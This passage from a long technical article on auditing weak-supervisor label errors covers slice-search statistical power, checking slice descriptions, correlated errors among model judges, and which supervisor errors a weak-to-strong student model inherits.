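| MuSiQue | 150 | 44% | 7 | 0 | 1.0%, 3.7%, 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 115 | 51% | 41 | 0 | 0.4%, 1.5%, 3.8% | 46–47 points |

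The empty result on MuSiQue is therefore weak evidence. A property shared by half of the dataset's questions, with a lift of 15 points, would explain about 17% of the model's errors, and JANUS would miss it nine times out of ten.

JANUS has no clear advantage over older methods. On the controlled task, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a 10% limit selected the same six properties as JANUS. When the researchers shuffled the errors on LongBench v2 so that no real pattern remained, JANUS still confirmed at least one property in 8.5% of trials, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 lowered the JANUS rate to 3.7%. A team with a fixed list of yes/no properties might as well use Benjamini–Hochberg and keep the held-out check.

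### How many gold labels an empty search needs

The JANUS audits had at most 160 examples, and the labelling job has 1,000 gold labels. Even so, the sample is too small for the diffuse version. To detect a difference between error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ in two equal groups, at the 5% level and with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is really there), each group needs about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

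gold labels. The constant 7.85 comes from the chosen level and power. For 11% against 9%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.18 / 0.0004, or about 3,500 per group and 7,000 in all. That is for one property named in advance. With a Bonferroni correction for ten properties the figure is about 6,000 per group. With the 1,000 gold labels it has, the team would detect any given property less than one time in five.

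The same kind of calculation gives the smallest lift that the existing sample could reliably detect. The table assumes 1,000 gold labels, an overall error rate of 10% and 80% power.

| Slice's share of messages | Gold labels in the slice | Smallest detectable lift, if it is the only candidate | Smallest detectable lift, if it is one of ten candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 500 | About 5 points | About 7 points |
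| 1 in 10 | 100 | About 10 points | About 13 points |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | About 39 points | About 48 points |

A team that tested its ten topic clusters and found nothing can be fairly confident that no cluster has a lift much above 13 points. It has learned little about slices with 1% of the messages, which could have a 40% error rate and go undetected. An empty search should come with a table like this, because two teams can both report no significant slices when one could have found a 5-point lift and the other only a 40-point lift.

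When a search is too complicated for a simple formula, a team can copy the simulation by Repantis and colleagues. The team plants an artificial slice of known size and lift in a sample like its own, runs the whole procedure many times and counts how often it finds the slice.

A minimum lift can also make a search miss real differences. JANUS requires a 10-point difference on the held-out set, so a true difference of 10 points passes that check only about half the time, however large the sample. A true difference of 2 points will almost never pass in a large sample.

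A team can detect diffuse error with fewer gold labels by testing its causes together. *GH-ESD* keeps a proposed error pattern only if the error rate rises steadily as items fit the description more strongly, instead of comparing items in a group with those outside it. In the diffuse version, the team would similarly test whether the error rate rises with the number of properties a message has. If the team had listed the ten properties and the direction of each effect in advance, this test would need only about 700 gold labels for 80% power, so the existing sample would be enough. Guessing the list correctly is hard, and a team that picks the properties by looking at the errors must test the count on fresh gold labels.

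### Checking the description of a slice

A team's description of a slice can be wrong even when the slice looks convincing. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* with 15 computer science students who had some machine learning experience. The researchers trained a model to detect objects in photographs. For each of five kinds of object, such as giraffes and broccoli, they took four slices from Domino, four from a similar tool called PlaneSpot and four made of randomly chosen errors, 60 slices in all.

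Each student saw the top 20 images from 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced each slice. For each slice, they described the images on which the model fails and marked the images that fitted the description. Three students described each slice, which produced 180 descriptions. The researchers then looked for new images that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points lower than on other images of the same object. They found enough new images to judge 136 descriptions.

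Of these descriptions, 73% were correct for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. The percentages depended on how the researchers retrieved the new images. The overall share of correct descriptions was 51% in the main analysis and 37% and 68% with two other retrieval methods, but the order of the three conditions stayed the same.

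The students found the tools' slices easier to describe than the random errors. Their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 images for the tools' slices and about 9 for the random errors. But for the tools' slices, the number of images a description fitted had almost no relation to whether it was correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of these slices. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of these slices, and for 30% they gave three different ones.

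Johnson and colleagues suggest that the design of the tools causes this. A search for high-error groups tends to pick the misclassified members of a group and leave out the correctly classified ones. In the labelling job, a slice might show 20 messages, 15 of them about refunds and nearly all mislabelled, even though the supervisor handles refund messages in general as well as any others. Reading more of the slice wouldn't reveal this. The team has to draw refund messages at random from the full data set, buy gold labels for them and compare their error rate with that of the other messages.

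A slice search also has to find the messages that fit the description, and if a model does the tagging, its mistakes will dilute the slice. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) work out the effect in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*. Suppose that in the unencoded version a tagger marks 10,000 messages as sarcastic, but only half of them are, and it misses another 5,000 sarcastic messages. The error rate is then 41% among tagged messages and 6.5% among the rest, so the lift appears to be about 35 points when it is actually 78.

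If the team knows how accurate the tagger is, it can recover the true error rate of the slice. Let *a* be the share of tagged messages that are truly sarcastic (0.5 here) and *b* the share of untagged messages that are truly not (0.944). If the supervisor's errors don't depend on the tagger's mistakes, the error rate among sarcastic messages is

[error rate of tagged × *b* − error rate of untagged × (1 − *a*)] / (*a* + *b* − 1),

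which gives 80%, the correct figure. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the independence assumption does not always hold. It would fail here if the supervisor and the tagger both missed the driest sarcasm, because the messages that the tagger overlooked would then be the ones the supervisor most often mislabelled.

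## Finding out why no slice appeared

Suppose the labelling team estimates 10,000 errors but cannot explain any of them, because a search of its ten topic clusters found no lift that remains significant after correction. Four tests can narrow down the reason, listed here roughly in order of effort. The team should first rule out a sample that was too small to show a slice.

### Relabelling with the same supervisor

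The team has the weak supervisor label the 1,000 gold messages several more times with different random seeds, then does the same with reworded instructions. This takes no expert time because the gold labels don't change. Errors that recur across attempts are systematic, and the rest are random.

Suppose the error rates in the four versions of the job apply independently at each attempt. The supervisor gets about 100 messages wrong in the first round. If the errors are random, it gets about 10 of those wrong again in the second round. In the unencoded version it repeats about 64 of the errors, because most of the 100 messages are sarcastic. In the diffuse version it repeats only about 11, because most messages have an error rate close to 10%, so a count of repeats can't separate diffuse error from random error. A set of rules, or a model that always picks its most likely answer, repeats all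 100 errors whatever caused them, so the team learns nothing about such a supervisor by changing the seed.

When the labels vary between attempts, repeated attempts also make the slice search more sensitive. One attempt shows only whether a message's label is right or wrong, while twenty give an error rate for that message. For the diffuse version, twenty attempts reduce the number of gold labels needed to detect one property's effect from about 7,000 to about 420, or about 720 after a Bonferroni correction for ten properties, so the existing sample would be large enough.

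Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, drew at least 30 answers to each question and measured a model's inconsistency as the share of its total error that came from variation between answers. A labelling team should be careful with this score because it can rise as a model becomes more accurate, even if its answers change less often. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, point out that a model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly in eight attempts out of nine gets the maximum score of 1, while a model that gives the same wrong answer in eight attempts out of nine gets 0.125. Counting the messages that the supervisor mislabels in all, most or few attempts is simpler and avoids the problem.

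Variation doesn't prove that an error is random. Graham and colleagues note that a consistent model can still change its answer when a question is ambiguous or when it has no preference. A supervisor may label an ambiguous message like "well, it got here in the end" a complaint in half its attempts, and it will do the same with similar messages. Graham and colleagues also asked 20 questions in three framings, with 20 answers to each framing, to separate the effect of wording from ordinary scatter. Where answers varied appreciably, most of the variation occurred within a single framing. That pattern came mainly from models fine-tuned on narrow data, so a team should repeat the comparison on its own supervisor. If labels change only when the wording changes, better instructions may remove the errors.

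An error that recurs may come from the question format or a faulty answer key. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed answers that 53 people on a graduate course had collected from models in the GPT-4.1 family, using their own prompts and 50 samples per question. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the questions for everyone who ran them, though that was usually only two or three people. Some of these errors probably came from the format, because shuffling the answer options changed GPT-4.1's most common answer on 44% of the 48 questions that Ding retested. A few of the answer keys also looked wrong or ambiguous. In the labelling job, a second expert should therefore recheck the gold label of any message that the supervisor always "mislabels".

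Some teams look for errors by checking whether a model's samples disagree, but this misses errors that recur across samples. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 samples from those on which its wrong answers varied. They scored each detector by the probability that it would rank a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on science questions, a detector based on disagreement scored 0.88 on the varying errors and 0.46 on the recurring ones.

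### Predicting errors from the full input

A search confined to an embedding can't find errors that are independent of it, but a model that takes the whole message as input might. The team trains a model on part of the gold sample to predict whether each weak label is wrong, then tests it on the rest. The model's input can include the message and the weak label but not the gold label, because comparing the two labels would reveal whether the weak label is wrong.

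The best possible score depends on the kind of error. On the same scale as above, a perfect sarcasm detector would score about 0.89 in the unencoded version. In the diffuse version, a predictor that knew all ten properties and their exact effects would score only about 0.60. If the team holds back 500 gold labels for measurement, the supervisor will be wrong on about 50 of them, and the score will have a standard error of about 0.04. The best diffuse score would then be barely distinguishable from guessing, and a predictor that had to learn the properties from the 50 errors outside the held-back set would do worse.

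A score clearly above 0.5 on the held-out labels shows that the errors depend on something in the message or the weak label. It doesn't identify the property. The team still has to describe the high-risk messages and check the description, as it would for a slice. A score near 0.5 has several explanations:

- The errors are random.
- The training sample contained too few errors.
- The cause is outside the message, such as who labelled it.
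- The errors follow a rule that is too hard to learn, like the odd-or-even rule with twenty hidden properties.

In a related test, Tan and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to spot a model's wrong answers from its internal activations. For the Llama model on science questions, the probe scored 0.92 on varying errors and 0.79 on recurring ones. With the activations of a second model that read the same question and answer, the score on recurring errors rose to 0.87. For another answering model, the best of four second models was a much larger one from a different family. This suggests using a predictor that is larger than the weak supervisor and unrelated to it. The evidence is indirect, though, because the probes used activations and their data contained as many wrong answers as right ones.

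### Searching the information outside the embedding

The team often has metadata that no text embedding captures, such as each message's channel, date, length and labeller. Grouping the gold sample by these fields takes almost no work.

Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, tested how much such information helps. They ran Domino on chest X-rays described by the image, the radiologist's report, and the metadata stored with the scan, such as the view position. An embedding model trained on medical images and text turned each description into numbers, with the metadata written as short phrases.

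The researchers planted three types of failure in X-ray classifiers:

- **Misleading correlation.** A classifier for collapsed lungs learned from data in which tubes and other supporting devices tended to appear in the patients without a collapsed lung.
- **Rare group.** A classifier for enlarged hearts saw very few side views of enlarged hearts, only 2% of its positive training images.
- **Noisy labels.** A classifier for abnormal findings learned from data in which 30% of the positive frontal images had flipped labels.

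Each type had 100 rounds, each with 1,000 training images and 300 test images, a fifth of them from the planted group. The classifier had to be at least 10 points less accurate on images with the planted property. The table shows the share of a slice's ten top-ranked images that belonged to the planted group, averaged over the rounds. The baseline, which uses no slice search, is the share of all misclassified images that had the planted property.

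| Information searched | Misleading correlation | Rare group | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Report only | 0.578 | 0.736 | 0.687 |
| Metadata only | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| Image and report | 0.565 | 0.696 | 0.649 |
| Image and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Report and metadata | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| All three | 0.568 | 0.742 | 0.513 |
| Baseline | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

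These figures somewhat overstate how well Domino would work in practice, because it returned up to five slices and the researchers scored the best one. A team that doesn't already know the error can't tell which slice is best.

In the rare-group test, the missed images were side views. The metadata recorded this directly, whereas an image embedding also records anatomy, exposure and much else. Metadata alone therefore scored 0.91, against 0.62 for images alone. Metadata had no such advantage in the correlation test, because supporting devices are visible in the image and often mentioned in the report. All seven searches in that test scored between 0.54 and 0.64.

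The noisy-label result needs another explanation, because the planted property was again the view position, which the metadata recorded. Even so, metadata alone scored only 0.36, and more than half of its runs produced no valid slice. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how Domino forms groups. The flipped labels raised the error rate on both positive and negative images, and the negative images outnumbered the planted group. Domino tends to select large groups with many errors, so it formed unstable clusters around the few planted images. Only three of the seven searches beat the baseline, although the paper reports half. All of them improved when the planted group made up 30% of the test images instead of 20%.

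For a slice search to find weak-label errors, a source must record their cause, and the errors must be concentrated enough for the search to form a group around it. A labelling team has an easier task than the noisy-label test in one respect, because it compares the weak labels directly with gold labels. If 30% of a group's labels were flipped, the group's measured error rate would be about 30 points higher, with no classifier in between to spread the errors.

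In the noisy-label test, the word that best distinguished the failures was "portable". Portable X-ray machines take frontal images, but only someone who knows how hospitals take X-rays could identify the right property from that word. A labelling team may need someone who knows how the messages were collected to interpret a similar word. The team should search each source on its own as well as in combination, because using all three sources together was never the best option in the X-ray study. However, each extra search adds candidates to correct for.

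The labeller's identity is especially worth checking. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (Dawson and Polikar, 2021) simulated dishonest labellers who gave the answer they thought second most likely. Three standard methods for learning from noisy labels pooled everyone's labels and failed as the share of dishonest labellers grew. A method that used each labeller's identity performed much better, until too many labellers were dishonest. A team that discards annotator names when it merges the labels can't run this check.

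A gap between annotators doesn't prove one of them is careless or dishonest, because one may have received harder messages. Giving the same messages to another annotator would show whether that happened. Finding no gap rules out only recorded properties as explanations for the errors.

### Comparing with a second supervisor

The last test uses a second supervisor trained on different data. The team can start by running it on the gold sample and counting how many of the first supervisor's 100 errors it repeats. If the two make errors independently and the second also has a 10% error rate, it will repeat about 10 of them. A much larger overlap suggests a shared misconception, messages that are hard for any model, or mistakes in the gold labels.

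The second supervisor can then label all 100,000 messages, and the team can look for errors where the two disagree. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on 18,000 messages, including 9,000 of the first supervisor's 10,000 errors. The other 1,000 would stay hidden because both supervisors got them wrong, and two wrong answers to a yes/no question always match. Without gold labels, the team can't tell those messages from the ones both labelled correctly. Labelling more messages doesn't help, for reasons given formally in the next section.

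Real supervisors share more errors than this. If two supervisors each have a 10% error rate and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both are wrong on

1% + ρ × 9%

of the messages. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of language models that judge which of two answers is better, found an average error correlation of 0.24 between different models. If the same figure held in the labelling job, about 3,200 errors would stay hidden and the disagreements would contain 6,800. Two judges in the study that differed only in their training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, which would hide about 4,400. A different model therefore reveals more than a retrained copy, but a large part of the error remains out of sight.

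Adding more supervisors has limited value for the same reason. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* estimates that ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that using different model families or prompt styles did not remove their shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine models from seven families amounted to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent votes when judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

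Other studies measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that pairs among 71 models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate pairs shared wrong answers more often. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure that adjusts for accuracy and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Small supervisors may therefore share fewer of their errors than leading models do, although they make more errors in total. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance, but each comparison used only 12 to 15 questions, and for one of the Claude models the difference could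 have been luck.

Random guessing is a lenient baseline for judging whether models share errors, because some wrong options are commonly chosen. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, instead estimated the expected agreement on each question from the other models' answers. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs still shared errors more often than expected. The excess was about half as large for the pairs whose writing patterns differed most, as measured by how well their outputs compressed together. It hardly varied with how much the outputs differed in meaning. A team could use the compression measure to choose its second supervisor, but the association was weak, and Tieman and Markou didn't test whether choosing this way improves results.

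Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Of the questions on which a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model always gave the same wrong answer, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model consistently repeated the error on only 9.6%. The figures differ partly because the 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues started from one model's errors and counted how many the other repeated. Their question is closer to the labelling team's. But the 9.6% is a favourable case for this test, because the second model was five times larger and probably knew more of the answers, and an error counted as shared only if that model repeated it consistently.

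Examples where the two supervisors disagree are good candidates for further gold labels. If the disagreements cluster in one annotator's work or one kind of message, they can reveal a slice that the embedding missed. Agreement is only weak evidence that a label is correct, because both supervisors may make the same error. If the second supervisor repeats most of the errors that gold labels exposed in the first, the team needs gold labels from people or sources that don't make the same mistakes.

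### Matching the results to a cause

The table applies when the supervisor's labels can vary between attempts and each test uses held-out gold labels. Most real data sets mix several causes, so a team's results may match parts of more than one row. The adversarial row applies to a person or process that hasn't yet reacted to the tests.

| Explanation | Relabelling | Prediction from the full input | Search outside the embedding | Second supervisor |
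|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse | Errors recur barely more often than chance | Slightly above guessing, 0.60 at best in the labelling job | Small gaps on many properties, none large | Overlap if both have the same weaknesses, with disagreements spread thinly |
| Unencoded | Most errors recur | Well above guessing if the predictor can recognise the property | A large gap only if some record tracks the property | Large overlap if both misread the property, otherwise disagreements gather around it |
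| Adversarial | Errors recur if the same person or process relabels by the same rule | Above guessing only if the rule depends on the message | Often a gap by annotator, source or date | Little overlap if the second supervisor is independent, with disagreements gathered around one source |
| Undersized sample | Recurrence is measurable, but the recurring errors are too few to group | The score changes greatly with the choice of held-out labels | Gaps appear and then fail on fresh gold labels | Too few gold errors to estimate the overlap |

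## Which errors the student copies

The supervisor errors that a search finds depend on its embedding and audit class, but the errors that the student copies depend on what the student can detect in the input and how the team trains it. A search can therefore find nothing even when the student will copy thousands of errors, and it can find a large slice that would not have harmed the student.

### What an ideal student learns

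An ideal student has so many weak labels that, for messages it can't tell apart, it always gives the most common label. In the unencoded version of the labelling job, the supervisor mislabels 80% of the 10,000 sarcastic messages and 2.2% of the other 90,000. If the student can recognise sarcasm, it learns the wrong answer for all 10,000 sarcastic messages, including the 2,000 that the supervisor labelled correctly, and the right answer for the rest. Its error rate is 10%, no better than the supervisor's.

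If the student can't tell sarcastic messages from the others, the wrong labels amount to 10% random noise. Most labels are right in every group of messages it can distinguish, so its error rate can approach zero. A search by topic finds nothing in either case.

The second result holds only if the student can tell complaints from other messages without using the property that misled the supervisor. This is easy if the property is irrelevant to the answer, such as the week in which an annotator was careless. It is harder with sarcasm, because a student that can't recognise sarcasm may misread the same messages however good the labels are.

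The arithmetic behind the noise result is short. Write the correct label as *f*(*x*), equal to +1 for a complaint and −1 otherwise, and suppose that each label is flipped independently with probability ρ. The average weak label for message *x* is then

(1 − ρ) × *f*(*x*) + ρ × (−*f*(*x*)) = (1 − 2ρ) *f*(*x*).

With ρ = 10%, the average is 0.8 *f*(*x*), which is smaller in magnitude than *f*(*x*) but has the same sign. A student that learns the average and rounds it to +1 or −1 recovers the correct label for any ρ below one half. It needs more labels than it would without the noise, as the next section discusses.

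The same formula works when the error rate varies between messages. In the diffuse version, a message with *k* of the ten properties has an error rate of 2*k*%, so its average weak label is (1 − 0.04*k*) *f*(*x*). The multiplier falls from 1 when *k* is zero to 0.6 when *k* is ten. Because it stays positive, the majority label is right everywhere, even for a student that recognises all ten properties. For sarcastic messages in the unencoded version, the multiplier is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the majority label is wrong.

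| What the wrong labels depend on | Error rate in the groups the student can form | Messages the ideal student gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the student can recognise | 10% in every group | 0 |
| Ten weak properties, all recognisable | Between 0% and 20% | 0 |
| One strong property, recognisable | 80% in one group, 2.2% elsewhere | 10,000 |

An ideal student corrects the supervisor's errors in any group where fewer than half the labels are wrong, and gets every message wrong in any group where more than half are. This can make the student worse than its supervisor. Suppose the supervisor labels 100,000 messages and its only errors are in a group of 19,600, where it mislabels 51%. About 10% of its labels are wrong, but a student that recognises the group gets 19.6% of all messages wrong.

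The diffuse errors disappear from the student's yes/no answers but remain in its probabilities. The student learns to give a complaint with *k* properties a probability of about 1 − 0.02*k*. If the team forwards only messages with a probability of at least 90%, it will miss every complaint with six or more of the properties. That is 38% of all complaints if complaints have the same mix of properties as other messages.

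Students are usually larger than the models that produce general-purpose embeddings, and they may recognise more properties. A student may therefore be able to use a property that the search embedding doesn't record.

### Experiments with errors of known structure

Real students have limited data and don't simply follow the majority. Burns and colleagues ran the original experiments on how such students respond to different kinds of error, in an appendix to their paper. They trained linear classifiers on a mid-sized GPT-4-family model's internal representations of questions from SciQ, a science data set. Each supervisor could use only the first *k* numbers in a representation, while the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly.

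The supervisors learned from 10,000 correctly labelled examples and labelled another 13,000 for the student. The student was hardly more accurate than its supervisor, and on test questions it agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right. A perfect student would agree with its supervisor only when the supervisor was right, so the extra agreement consisted of copied mistakes.

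The researchers then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct labels, flipping enough of them at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. The student became much more accurate than these labels. In a third test, they added random flips to the labels of the supervisor with 300 features. The student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, ending up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips.

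The second group of experiments used full language models and the equally inaccurate label sets described earlier, such as those with random errors or errors on the longest prompts. One further set had errors on the shortest prompts, and another had errors on the examples where a strong model trained on correct labels was least confident. The researchers compared all these sets with the weak model's own labels.

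The share of the performance gap that students recovered varied widely between these sets. Students trained on the weak model's own errors often improved at first and then began to copy them. Students began copying much sooner when the errors were on the longest prompts, which are easy to recognise. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt that stated the supervisor's label and asked for the model's opinion, so the student could copy the supervisor just by reading that sentence. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. An extra training term that pushes the student towards its own confident predictions raised the share to about 0.8 on the original tasks but only to 0.046 with the added sentence, where results varied greatly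 between tasks.

A labelling team could accidentally create a mild form of this condition. If each message carries an annotator's initials, a queue name or a tag that the supervisor's rules use, the weak label may be easier for the student to predict from that text than from the complaint. Removing such fields before training takes little work, though the team should keep them for its own checks.

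Students copied less when their supervisors were ordinary weak models. In all three main settings (language tasks, chess puzzles and chatbot preferences), larger students agreed less with their supervisors, and the strongest students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not continue. Their weak models' mistakes may have been hard for a large model to represent, but a very capable future model will probably represent human behaviour well and could easily imitate human mistakes.

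In a test on images, AlexNet, an old image classifier, labelled 40,000 photographs with 56.6% accuracy. The students were linear classifiers on the features of two newer networks that had learned from images without labels. The stronger student reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct labels, so it closed about two fifths of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and what it could reach with correct labels. The weaker student reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with correct labels, closing nearly three fifths of a smaller gap.

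Weak labels can also make a strong model worse than it was with no fine-tuning, as happened on chess puzzles with some students trained by much weaker supervisors.

### The student's error as a floor plus a transmitted part

Li and Cai derive an exact formula for what a student copies when its representation is fixed. Suppose the correct answer for input *x* is a number *f*(*x*), the weak label is *g*(*x*), and the supervisor's error is *e* = *g* − *f*. With unlimited data, the student learns the weighted sum of its features that is closest to the weak labels in squared error.

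Any function of the input splits into a part that the student's features can express and a part that is uncorrelated with all of them. Write these parts of the error as *e*ₛ and *e*ᵣ, and do the same for the correct answer, so that *f* = *f*ₛ + *f*ᵣ. The student can only learn the expressible part of the weak labels, which is *f*ₛ + *e*ₛ. It therefore differs from the correct answer by *e*ₛ − *f*ᵣ. Those two terms are uncorrelated, so their squares add:

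student's squared error = E[*f*ᵣ²] + E[*e*ₛ²].

The first term is a floor, the error the student would have even with perfect labels, because its features can't express the whole answer. The second term is the transmitted error. The supervisor's squared error is E[*e*ₛ²] + E[*e*ᵣ²], and the student filters out E[*e*ᵣ²]. The student is therefore better than its supervisor exactly when E[*e*ᵣ²] is larger than the floor.

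Supervisors with equal average error can therefore be of quite different value to a student. In an example from Li and Cai, the student's error has a floor of 2, and two supervisors have squared errors of 8 and 2, an average of 5. If the student filters out all of the first supervisor's error and copies all of the second's, its own errors are 2 and 4, an average of 3, which is better than the supervisors' average. If it copies the first supervisor's error and filters out the second's, its errors are 10 and 2, an average of 6, which is worse.

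If the team knows only the supervisor's total error and the student's floor, the student's error could be anything from the floor to the floor plus that total. This is true even with several supervisors and exact knowledge of how strongly each pair's errors overlap. Choosing or weighting supervisors by their own accuracy can therefore work poorly. Li and Cai simulated supervisors with structured errors and found that a supervisor's accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with its value to the student, compared with 0.70 when the errors had no preferred direction. They leave open how often this happens with real supervisors.

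The formula requires ordinary least squares because regularisation shrinks a student's predictions, so a wrong label can improve them. If the correct answer is 1 and the student halves everything it learns, correct labels lead it to predict 0.5, while a supervisor that always answers 2 leads it to predict 1.

The formula also measures squared error, which can disagree with accuracy. With labels coded as ±1, the supervisor in the labelling job has a squared error of 0.4 in every version, because a tenth of its labels are wrong and each wrong label has a squared error of 4. The transmitted error is 0.04 for a student that can't recognise the cause, 0.044 for one that recognises all ten diffuse properties, and 0.258 for one that recognises sarcasm. The student that recognises sarcasm therefore has a lower squared error than its supervisor, but after its outputs are rounded to yes or no, it is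 wrong on just as many messages.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Li and Cai prove that without gold labels, a team can't tell which errors a student will inherit, even if it labels millions of messages with its supervisors and trains many candidate students on them. In their example, each input is described by three independent coin flips, *u*, *z* and *v*, each +1 or −1. The student's features include *u* and *z* but not *v*. One supervisor answers 2*u* + *z* + *v*, and the other answers −2*u* + *z* − *v*.

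Suppose the correct answer is either ½*u* + *v* or −½*u* − *v*. The inputs, weak labels and trained students are identical in both cases, but the results are reversed:

| Correct answer | First supervisor's error, then its student's | Second supervisor's error, then its student's | Best weights for the two supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½*u* + *v* | 3.25, then 4.25 | 11.25, then 8.25 | 5/8 and 3/8 |
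| −½*u* − *v* | 11.25, then 8.25 | 3.25, then 4.25 | 3/8 and 5/8 |

Without gold labels, any rule for predicting whether a student will improve on its supervisor is wrong at least half the time, either when the student does improve or when it doesn't.

A weak label is the correct answer plus the supervisor's error, so adding any function to the correct answer and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves the weak labels unchanged. Disagreements between supervisors reveal only how their errors differ, because any error they all share cancels out. A second supervisor therefore can't expose the messages that both get wrong in the same way, however many messages it labels.

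Disagreement between the student and its supervisor is an imperfect substitute for gold labels. If the student's features can express the correct answer exactly, the lowest error it can reach is zero, and its improvement over the supervisor equals the average squared difference between its outputs and the weak labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proves a looser version for a wider family of losses and for students that aren't linear. The student's expected error is at most the supervisor's, minus their disagreement, plus a remainder that depends on how the student relates to the supervisors that could have trained it.

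The team can measure how much the student and supervisor disagree, but it can't check the floor or the remainder without gold labels. In the coin-flip example, the squared difference between each student and its supervisor is 1. The first supervisor's student has a squared error 1 higher than the supervisor's when the correct answer is ½*u* + *v*, and 3 lower when it is −½*u* − *v*.

### How many gold labels the choice needs

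A few gold labels can settle the choice between students because most of the comparison needs none. If two students give outputs *s* and *t*, the difference between their squared errors is

E[*s*²] − E[*t*²] − 2E[*f* × (*s* − *t*)].

The team can compute the first two terms from unlabelled inputs. To compute the third, it multiplies each gold label by the difference between the two students' outputs and averages the results.

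Weighting *m* supervisors optimally for the student requires at most *m* − 1 averages of this kind. With *n* gold labels coded as ±1 and ample unlabelled data, Li and Cai show that choosing the weights this way adds at most (*m* − 1)/*n* to the expected squared error. For five supervisors and the existing 1,000 gold labels, that is 0.004, compared with a supervisor's squared error of 0.4. The bound doesn't depend on how many features the student has. For noisy gold labels, they prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case by more than a constant factor. Knowing the exact rule that produced each supervisor would reduce the extra error further, but a team that uses language models as supervisors doesn't have such a rule.

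Predicting whether the student will beat the labels it learns from takes more gold labels when the two are close. The number needed also depends on how similar the supervisors are. In simulations, Li and Cai counted the gold labels needed to keep the chance of any wrong verdict at 10%. When the comparisons all depended on the same unknown quantity, 100 to 110 gold labels were enough for anything from 2 to 256 supervisors. When they depended on unrelated quantities, the number rose from 175 for 2 supervisors to 749 for 256.

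These costs hold only if the gold sample covers the inputs that matter. A random sample of 1,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing none from a group that makes up one message in a thousand, and a 90% chance if the group makes up one in ten thousand. If the students differ mainly on such a group, comparing them on the sample can lead to choosing the wrong one. Li and Cai construct cases in which all the average relationships between supervisors and students stay fixed while the loss from missing rare groups goes from almost nothing to a large amount.

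### Searching in the student's own features

The formula for a student with fixed features also says where to look for transmitted error. The transmitted part *e*ₛ is itself a weighted sum of the student's features, and its correlation with the supervisor's whole error is

E[*e*ₛ × *e*] = E[*e*ₛ²] + E[*e*ₛ × *e*ᵣ] = E[*e*ₛ²],

because *e*ᵣ is uncorrelated with everything the features can express. So if any error is transmitted, some weighted sum of the student's features correlates with the supervisor's error. If no weighted sum correlates with it, the student filters out all of the error.

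Given enough gold labels, a search that tests every weighted sum of the student's features can therefore find any error the student copies. The proof about errors independent of the embedding gave no such guarantee, because its search used an embedding unrelated to the student. A team should run at least one search in the student's representation, using the weak label minus the gold label instead of a flag for right or wrong. If the student recognises sarcasm, for example, this search can group the sarcastic messages in the gold sample.

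With 1,000 gold labels, this guarantee is mostly theoretical. Large language models represent each input as thousands of numbers, and a weighted sum of 1,000 of them can fit 1,000 gold labels exactly, whatever caused the errors. On average, each independent feature adds about 0.4/1,000 of apparent transmitted error by chance, which is the supervisor's squared error divided by the sample size. A thousand features add about 0.4, more than the 0.258 that a student copies when it recognises sarcasm. Testing only the 50 directions in which the messages vary most would reduce the chance component to about 0.02, but the search would miss any property that those directions don't capture.

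Fine-tuning removes the guarantee because it changes the student's representation. During training, the student can build a feature that it didn't have when the team ran the search. For example, it may combine weak traces of tone from several layers into a usable sarcasm detector, because doing so helps it predict the weak labels.

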